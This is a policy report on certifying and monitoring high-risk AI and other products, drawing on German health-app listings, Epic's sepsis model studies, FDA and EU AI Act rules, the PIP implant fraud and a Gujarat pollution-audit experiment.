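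The insurers' association attributes all 16 removals to a failure to prove any benefit. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* (2025), a conference paper, gives more detail on 11 of them. The evidence showed too little effect for six apps, manufacturers withdrew four, and one manufacturer did not finish its study in time. Some of the removed apps may work even though their makers did not prove it.

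The deadlines have been hard to enforce. Nearly all of the seven apps removed in 2025 had been on trial for more than 12 months, and the most expensive app in the directory was on trial for 29 months. The longest case involved sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine that was provisionally listed in October 2022. The institute removed it after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit. The manufacturer went to court and won an emergency order that put the app back in the directory. A higher court's decision led to its final removal in January 2026, more than three years after the first listing. An authority that grants provisional approval to an AI system should expect similar lawsuits, because the supplier already has customers and income to lose.

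### Who pays while the evidence is missing

During the first year, a manufacturer can set any price, whether or not it has proved a benefit. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but the insurers' association cannot negotiate it until the trial has ended. Until then, insurers keep paying the manufacturer's price, and they claim the difference back later. For the 40 apps with a settled price, the average price per prescription period, usually three months, fell from €552 to €227.

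GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that €119 million of the roughly €400 million insurers have spent on the apps was above the average negotiated price. Insurers have no right to reclaim €56 million of this excess, because it relates to the first year. They can reclaim the other €63 million in principle, but nine manufacturers have reported insolvency. One of them, the maker of sinCephalea, may have owed insurers €10 million at the time.

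The insurers want Parliament to abolish provisional listing. AOK-Bundesverband, a large group of insurers, repeated the demand in its August 2026 statement *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* and asked for the same proof of benefit as for other treatments. heise online's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps* reports the objection that the insurers' account is "distorted", because even a provisional listing requires studies that point to a benefit.

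Free pricing seems to be the larger problem, judging by the insurers' figures. They paid nearly €8 million in first-year fees for apps that later left the directory, and they may lose another €25 million in unpaid refunds for such apps. Both sums are well below the €56 million of first-year overpayment. Germany could apply the negotiated price from the first day, as the insurers also propose, and still keep the trial period. A hospital that hosts an AI trial could protect itself similarly by holding back part of the fee until the system is certified.

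Some manufacturers also advertise provisional apps as having "clinically confirmed" effectiveness, although the institute has not finished assessing them. Patients then cannot tell a provisional listing from a permanent one. A provisional AI certificate would carry the same risk unless the rules required suppliers to say that it is provisional wherever they mention it.

### The new duty to measure performance in use

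In January 2026 the German government added a duty to keep measuring digital health applications after approval. The Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, published the rules as the *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026). They took effect on 1 February, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026).

Manufacturers must record how many minutes a week patients use an app, how often they open it and when they stop using it. For an app prescribed for 90 days or more, three weeks without use counts as stopping. The first figures are due on 15 April 2027, and results on patients' self-rated health and satisfaction are due a year later. Patients may decline to answer these questions, and those who found the app useless may be the least likely to reply.

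The duty to report regularly applies only to permanently listed apps, although manufacturers of provisional apps must collect usage data in their studies. The reports are also too slow to give early warning. Figures for the first half of a year are due by 15 October, so the institute might not learn until October about a problem that began in January.

Insurers and manufacturers disagree about most of this system, but both call the new duty excessive bureaucracy from which nobody will learn anything. GAIA, which makes such apps, rejected the plan in an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Änderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung für DiGA*, 2025) and asked for measurement based on outcomes instead. The objection has some force. Minutes of use are easy to count, but they don't show whether a patient stopped opening an app because it failed or because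 it worked.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's stored scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

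A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold tested, Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The patients an alert was most likely to help were those with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 of them. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it.

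The gap may exist partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by following the doctor's suspicion. Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

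By the time of the Michigan study, the model had been in use for about three years, with far more exposure than most one-year trials would provide. That exposure was no evidence of accuracy because hardly anyone had compared the scores with what happened to the patients. When software fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the failure is harder to notice than an engine stopping in flight, because the doctor finds the illness later and nothing about the case suggests a software fault. The Michigan hospital did have the data needed to check the model. If a hospital has kept the scores, someone can still turn years of use into a track record by comparing them with patient outcomes.

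### What the second version showed

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that fixed the main design problems researchers had identified and that each hospital could adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, although nobody had yet published an outside test covering several health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version, four years after the Michigan study.

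The new model performed better than the old version on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. This time the vendor's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outside results or below them. The comparison was possible because the hospitals kept the old version running in the background after switching their alerts to the new one. An AI trial could do the same whenever a supplier replaces a model.

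False alarms remained common. When the researchers set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one. The threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from a score of 14 at one hospital to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

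Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group. The model scored patients in 198,494 visits, but doctors never saw the scores.

| Test | Hospital visits | AUC | Sepsis cases missed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 67% | 12% |
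| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 40%, by choice of threshold | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 18% | 11% |

The last two rows show the same trade-off. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

Results also depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same visits and found 5,832 cases (AUC 0.89), 3,881 cases (AUC 0.85) or 2,366 cases (AUC 0.94). If an authority let the supplier choose the definition, the supplier could pick the one that gave the most favorable results.

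Running the software silently, without showing its alerts to doctors, removes another source of error. The most widely used definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, a false alarm can be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals did show the alerts, found that sepsis rates were similar to those in earlier years. This suggests that the effect was small but does not rule it out.

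Local training complicates certification. If every hospital adjusts the model to its own patients, each runs a slightly different version, and their records cannot simply be combined. A certificate could cover the training procedure and require each hospital to confirm the result on its own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend such local checks.

### How continuous monitoring works

Monitoring starts with a log in which the hospital has to record, for each case, the inputs the system received, the version that processed them, its output, the time, and what the staff did next. The hospital needs the version number to tell whether an update caused a change, and it needs the staff's response because an error that staff corrected would otherwise look like a success.

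The next step is to check the inputs. A program compares each day's data with data from the period when the system was known to work, looking for missing fields, impossible values and shifts in the average. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, the numbers rise about 88-fold, and the program will catch the change within minutes.

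Staff then have to find out whether the system was right, which is usually the most expensive step. Checking a cancer scan result may require a biopsy, and checking a discharge decision may require a month of follow-up. If the hospital cannot check every case, it should check a random sample, because checking only the cases that led to complaints would miss errors nobody noticed. Patients whom a sepsis model does not flag may also get fewer tests, so its misses are harder to find than its false alarms.

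Each month, the hospital plots the error rate among these checked cases on a control chart, a tool factories have used for a century to tell a real change from ordinary variation. The hospital investigates if the rate rises above a set line, often three standard deviations above the normal rate.

The last step is a response the hospital has agreed in advance, including who has the authority to switch the system off. Returning to the previous version (rollback) works if an update caused the problem, but not if the patients have changed, because the old version will be used on the same patients. In that case, the hospital must retrain the system, restrict its use or go back to working without it, so staff need to remain able to do the job themselves.

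### A worked example

Suppose a tool handles 2,000 cases a month and normally gets 5% of them wrong. Staff establish the true outcome for a random 10%, or 200 cases. The standard deviation of the monthly error rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points.

The alarm line is 9.6%, which is three times that distance above 5%, so the alarm sounds if staff find 20 or more errors among the 200 cases.

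Now the true error rate rises to 8%. Staff will find 16 errors in an average month, too few to trigger the alarm, and the chance of an alarm in any one month is only 18%. The hospital can do better by pooling several months, because a larger sample brings the alarm line closer to the normal rate. The number of checked cases at which the line falls to 8% is

n = 3² × 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.08 − 0.05)² = 475.

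At 200 checked cases a month, collecting 475 takes about two and a half months, so the alarm would typically sound at the third monthly review. If staff knew every outcome, they would have that many cases in about a week, and the first monthly review would almost certainly reveal the change.

| Cases checked after the change | Alarm line | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (one month at 10%) | 9.6% | 18% |
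| 600 (three months at 10%) | 7.7% | 59% |
| 1,200 (six months at 10%) | 6.9% | 92% |
| 2,000 (one month, all cases) | 6.5% | 99% |

The higher error rate causes 60 extra errors a month. A hospital that checks only a tenth of cases will therefore typically have about 180 extra errors before an alarm, compared with 60 at a hospital that checks them all. If the true outcome takes two months to appear, each hospital will have another 120 extra errors before the alarm.

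Lowering the alarm threshold to two standard deviations would speed up detection, raising the chance of an alarm in the first month from 18% to 43%. But it would also raise the chance of a false alarm in a normal month from about 0.3% to 2.4%. A hospital with 50 such tools would go from one false alarm every seven or eight months to more than one a month, and its staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

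A rise in missed cases is much harder to detect when the condition is rare. At the rate Dutta and colleagues found, a random sample of 200 patients would include about six with sepsis. If the share of missed cases rose from 18% to 30%, staff would typically find two missed cases instead of one. To notice the difference, a hospital would have to search for patients with sepsis, perhaps through discharge records.

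### What real-time monitoring misses

Suppliers often describe monitoring as "real-time". Software can track a system's inputs and outputs as they occur, but harm usually becomes visible later, after somebody has followed up the patient. A dashboard may therefore show that the data look normal and the server is running without showing whether the advice is correct.

Input checks can miss changes in what the data mean. If doctors begin giving a new drug that lowers fever, patients' temperatures may still fall within the usual range, but a normal temperature becomes weaker evidence that a patient has no infection. False alarms are also common. Inputs shift every winter as more patients arrive with influenza, but the system may handle these cases well.

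In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of patients who triggered an alert from Epic's original model each day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 US hospitals, according to researchers led by Wong. Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. Hospitals could tell whether the model had become less accurate or the patients had become sicker only by comparing the alerts with patient outcomes.

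Dutta and colleagues calculated the new model's accuracy week by week and found no drift. However, they measured it only from 17 March to 31 August, which included most of spring and summer but no full winter. A twelve-month trial would have included the winter months.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical AI. It addresses the problem of changing versions with the predetermined change control plan. When a developer applies for approval, it can list the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the possible effects on patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

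This approach is more flexible than the industrial standards, under which a changed product generally has to start a new record. The developer relies on tests agreed in advance instead of claiming that past use proves the new version safe. The plan's reliability therefore depends on the quality of those tests. Epic's first model scored well in the company's own evaluation, so a plan that relied on similar tests could have let a poor update through.

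The FDA has asked for less monitoring. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommends that developers describe how they will track an AI device's performance after sale, but the guidance is not binding. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how hospitals and developers should measure performance in real use and detect drift, but this request created no new requirements.

TEMPO, a pilot programme announced in December 2025, comes closer to the German model. Under it, the FDA lets selected manufacturers supply digital devices for chronic conditions without some of the usual authorisations while they collect data on real-world performance. The devices are for use in a Medicare programme that pays care providers in full only if enough patients reach set health targets. This gives the people who choose a device a stronger reason to care whether it works than the German model does.

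Other software may never go through FDA review. US law exempts some programs that advise doctors, as long as the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its interpretation of that exemption, including for some programs that offer a single recommendation. For exempt tools, the hospital may be the only organisation able to check performance.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled at least once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, though the true share may be lower because many of the devices were too new for later recalls to have occurred. A twelve-month trial would probably uncover many of the faults that lead to recalls before full approval, but not most of them.

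### How many hospitals check their AI

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models, and most of these hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their patient-records software. Among the users, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. In the 2024 survey, published by the federal office for health technology, 82% of users reported checking accuracy and 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after installation.

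These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how much continuous monitoring hospitals do. A hospital can truthfully answer "yes" after a single check, or after monitoring only the inputs. More than 100 organisations have continued to use Epic's original model, which suggests that hospitals do not always replace software after a poor result in a published test.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins, and those belonging to larger groups, were more likely to test models locally. If a year of monitored use were required, the evidence would therefore tend to come from well-funded hospitals. Small rural hospitals have different patients and fewer staff to catch errors, so the authority would need to pay some of them to take part or limit the certificate to hospitals like those in the trial.

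## European product certification: paid certifiers and the AI Act

In the European Union, private companies check many risky products before sale, including heart valves and lifts, and the manufacturer pays the company that checks its product. The AI Act, a 2024 law, extends this system to some AI. The Act requires certification before these systems build up a record of real-world use, whereas a twelve-month rule would require that record first.

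### How a product gets its CE mark

EU law sets out in general terms what a product must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough.

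For simple products, the manufacturer checks its own work, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. For riskier ones, the law requires certification by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify that type of product. The manufacturer chooses a notified body anywhere in the EU, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The CE mark looks the same in both cases, though on many products a four-digit number beside it identifies the notified body.

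Accreditation is the main check on certifiers. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, describes how it works. Each country has one such body, a non-profit public authority that tests whether certifiers are competent and impartial and then monitors them. Accreditation is the preferred way for a certifier to prove its competence, but not the only one.

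Scholars have criticised the EU for relying on private certifiers that have contracts with the companies they assess. A certifier that is stricter than its competitors may lose customers, so accreditation has to be strong enough to counter that pressure. However, the certifier in the best-known European failure mostly followed the rules.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, was once among the world's largest makers of breast implants. Its approved design used medical-grade silicone from an American supplier, NuSil. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. About 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, though not all contained the industrial gel.

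PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. It examined the design documents and the factory's quality system, then checked periodically that PIP was following that system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the industrial silicone and the related paperwork before each visit.

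French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel at the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Mas was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. A British expert review found in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, and that the difference was detectable within five years. It did not find that the gel was toxic.

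A twelve-month record would probably have missed the higher rupture rate of PIP's implants. Invoices could have revealed the fraud much sooner, because PIP bought too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. An auditor of an AI system could make similar comparisons, using evidence that the supplier does not control. The number of decisions in the log should match the hospital's own count of patients, and the software running on the wards should be identical to the file that the auditor examined.

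### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone PIP was using. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier owes patients damages.

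Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020, in a separate case brought by a health insurer, it ruled that certifiers who neglect their duties can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always argued that PIP deceived it too.

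Under the European ruling, a certifier had to act on signs of fraud but had no general duty to do the checks most likely to uncover them. A service-record rule for AI would need to spell out those checks, including access to raw logs and unannounced visits, because a court may not infer them from a general duty to audit.

### How the EU tightened the rules

In 2013 the Commission recommended that certifiers of medical devices, known as notified bodies, visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years. It also recommended that they test samples and compare the raw materials a factory buys with the products it makes. A regulation that year brought in experts from the Commission and other member states to help assess notified bodies, so that a country would no longer judge its own certifiers alone.

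A 2017 medical devices regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. It also generally barred a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The manufacturer still chose and paid the certifier. The next section describes an experiment in Gujarat in which researchers tested changing this arrangement.

Stricter checks take more of the certifiers' time. In 2023 the EU postponed the Medical Device Regulation's deadlines for many older devices, to as late as 2028, partly because the certifiers, known as notified bodies, could not process all the applications in time. A rule requiring an audit of every AI system in a critical sector could run into the same shortage of certifiers.

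### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* page reproduces the rules on who must assess each kind before sale. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself |
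| Safety systems for electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | The provider |
| Credit scoring, recruitment and education | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products listed in the Act | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |
| AI in cars, trains and aircraft | Separate laws apply |

The Act therefore requires no outside audit of AI that protects a power grid. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change this. It rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products but not the paragraph that assigns infrastructure to self-assessment. It also moved machinery into the group of products covered by separate laws.

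Self-assessment consists mainly of checking documents. Under the Act's sixth annex, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider has to test the system before this stage, but nobody else has to repeat the tests.

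Many infrastructure systems are exempt even from this. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Software that adjusts traffic lights to traffic conditions qualifies, but software that forecasts electricity demand does not, as long as other equipment handles the core safety functions. The government must also have designated the operator as a critical entity, so identical software could be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

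Hospitals get more outside scrutiny because much medical software counts as a medical device. The Act also lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. If a triage tool is also a medical device, the 2026 amendments clarify that its provider must follow the procedure in medical device law. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made devices need no notified body, even when they inform life-or-death decisions. The AI Act does not treat those exempt devices as high-risk, because a product qualifies only if the law covering it requires a third-party assessment.

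### What the notified body examines

Jacobs and colleagues found that many procedures in older product laws include no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. A notified body could approve a sample of a product without checking how the company would monitor its AI after sale. The 2026 amendments appear to close much of that gap by requiring a quality system assessment for AI in products such as medical devices and extending the AI Act's rules on periodic audits to these products.

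Under those rules, a notified body can examine the training data and carry out its own tests. It can access the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. The rules do not mention unannounced visits, although PIP's founder said advance notice allowed his staff to hide the evidence.

The amendments also change who chooses the certifier in a few cases. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the assignment if the work is poor. The provider still pays the notified body directly but cannot switch to another one, which should weaken the certifier's incentive to please the provider. But the arrangement excludes infrastructure and most regulated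 products, so it will mainly affect biometric systems.

### Testing before sale: six months, or twelve at most

Article 60 of the Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before certification. A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend the test by up to six more months by notifying the authority and explaining why. The 2026 amendments opened this testing to AI in medical devices and similar products but kept the time limit.

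The Act therefore allows tests of at most twelve months, the minimum a twelve-month rule would require. A provider that lost a few weeks to a software fault would have no time to make them up. To require a year's record, the EU would have to raise the limit or run the trials in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. The six-month limit does not apply in the sandboxes, but member states have until 2 August 2027 to open them.

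Article 60 also normally requires participants to give informed consent. Unconscious patients cannot do that, so a test of emergency triage might leave out some of the sickest people the system is meant to help. Staff must be able to reverse or ignore the system's outputs, which protects patients but means the test provides evidence only about supervised use.

For cars, trains, aircraft and machinery, the amendments let each member state decide whether to allow such tests. States that allow them must keep the time limit and the consent rule, but they need not require outputs to be reversible, since some outputs, such as a car's braking, cannot be undone.

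### Monitoring and incident reports after sale

After certification, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must write a monitoring plan before sale. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for these plans, but under the amendments it will only publish guidance that includes a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this lets providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. It may also make their results harder to compare, unlike aviation's shutdown rates, which every airline calculates the same way.

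The Act sets no minimum amount of use that the record must cover and no failure rate at which a system must be withdrawn. Providers could meet the duty with anything from a full check against patient outcomes to a simple dashboard of inputs.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most incidents with medical devices fall under separate reporting rules.

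The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The final amendments did not change this wording. A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a city-wide blackout that engineers fix within hours might not qualify unless it also hurts somebody or causes serious damage. Near misses do not count either, so under this definition Waymo would not have had to report that its cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway without hitting anything.

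### Certificate first or record first

The two orders differ most in how many people a hidden fault can affect before anyone notices it. In the first section's example, a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 unit-years has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a year at 100 sites. In the Act's usual six months the chance is 5%, so the system would probably be certified under either order.

If 20,000 sites then installed it, the first failure would come after about 18 days on average. If staff recognised the cause and the provider reported it within 15 days, about one more failure would probably occur before the authority received the report. Monitoring after sale can find a rare fault far sooner than a small trial because so many more sites are using the system, but the harm falls on the patients or customers who encounter the fault first.

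That speed depends on someone recognising the failure. If nobody does, as with most of the cases that Epic's first sepsis model missed, a provider that waits for complaints has nothing to report under Article 73. An audited year before certification has a clear advantage here, because somebody has to check the outputs against what happened.

Expanding in stages would combine the two orders, but the AI Act has no general rule requiring it. A provider that passes its own assessment can sell to any number of customers.

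### The timetable and the systems already in use

The strictest duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including infrastructure, credit and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed the duties because standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

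Systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, even if the provider sold only one before the relevant date. For example, a company that lawfully sells one copy of its grid software in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years without assessing it under the Act.

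This gives providers a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid improving them. A company that redesigns its software to fix a fault may have to put it through the full assessment, which it could avoid by leaving the fault alone. Under a service-record rule, by contrast, a version that has run unchanged for three years can have a useful record. The authority could certify it quickly if that record was complete and good, and refuse if it was not.

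### Few standards, few assessors

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first standard, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers AI providers' quality management systems. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

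The first standard concerns how a company organises its work. It does not set an acceptable error rate for a triage tool.

Until the remaining standards are in place, providers of biometric systems must use a notified body. Once the standards cover all the requirements, a provider that follows them can choose to assess its own systems, so progress on standards could reduce the number of independent assessments.

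Certifiers are also only starting to qualify. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that in March 2026 DEKRA, another large German company, became the first company accredited under the Act. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* lists three kinds of biometric system that the company can now assess. Accreditation demonstrates competence, but a member state still has to designate the company before it can act as a notified body.

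To increase the supply of certifiers, the amendments let notified bodies for medical devices and other products also assess AI, if national authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. Applicants must also state which technologies they can assess, from a list that separates image analysis, generative AI and newer kinds such as AI agents. This should stop a certifier that knows only X-ray software from approving an agent that runs part of a hospital.

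### Should providers assess themselves?

Lawmakers defended self-assessment partly by arguing that certifiers had long experience of product safety but little of AI. They presented self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase. An inexperienced auditor can do harm by giving false assurance about a system it does not understand. If only a handful of bodies can do the work, a universal requirement would also create a queue that delays safe systems as well as dangerous ones. The delay would most affect developers that release a new version every few months.

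Cost is a weaker argument. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 2–4%. The estimate predates the standards and the assessors, so the actual cost could be much higher. Even several times that amount would hardly matter to a power company, though it might matter to a start-up with one product and no customers.

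Some critics think the Act already overregulates high-risk AI. Raposo (2026) makes this case in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the 2026 amendments only bought the EU more time. On that view, requiring outside audits or a year of recorded use would add to the overregulation.

The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider has a financial interest in passing. PIP had to deceive a certifier to get its certificate, whereas a provider of grid software can approve its own documents. National authorities may demand those documents later, but they have to know which systems to check, and the Act keeps infrastructure systems out of its public EU database. Grid operators answer to energy regulators, and many have good engineers, so the supplier is not the only one checking the software. But an operator depends on the supplier for most of what it knows about the model.

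TÜV Rheinland was legally independent of PIP but still missed the fraud for years because it relied on what the company chose to show it. A notified body that read only an AI provider's documents would likewise add little to self-assessment. It would be much more useful if it could collect logs directly from hospitals or grid operators, test the installed software and make unannounced visits.

Article 43 allows the Commission, without a new law, to require assessment by notified bodies for infrastructure, credit and the other self-assessed uses. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available. It will find self-assessment harder to judge than the number of notified bodies, because the incident reports will leave out near misses and the failures that nobody recognised.

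## Factory audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists tested how often auditors go easy on the companies that pay them, which a single scandal such as PIP can't show. For two years, they changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, then compared the auditors' pollution readings with independent ones.

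### The ordinary system

In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The Gujarat High Court then ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside body. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

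As safeguards, the court had required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified by the board every two years. An audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row, a limit similar to the one the EU later set for lead auditors of medical devices. The board could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

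### What the researchers changed

The researchers randomly selected 233 factories for new rules, while the other 240 continued as before. A factory under the new rules had to accept an auditor drawn at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this type, so they did not compete with the auditors for business.

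In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old rules so the researchers could compare the two systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The results for dust in chimney gases show the difference most clearly. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

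| Share of dust readings | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old rules: just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: just below it | 39% | 14% |

The re-checks did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that auditors had reported, so auditors must have been inventing many of the figures. If the re-checks had found the same cluster, it could have been innocent, because a factory may clean its smoke only as much as the law requires.

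Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as within the limits, but the re-checks found that 56% were, so roughly 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Around 30% of factories filed no report in a given year, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the reduction was 19 points.

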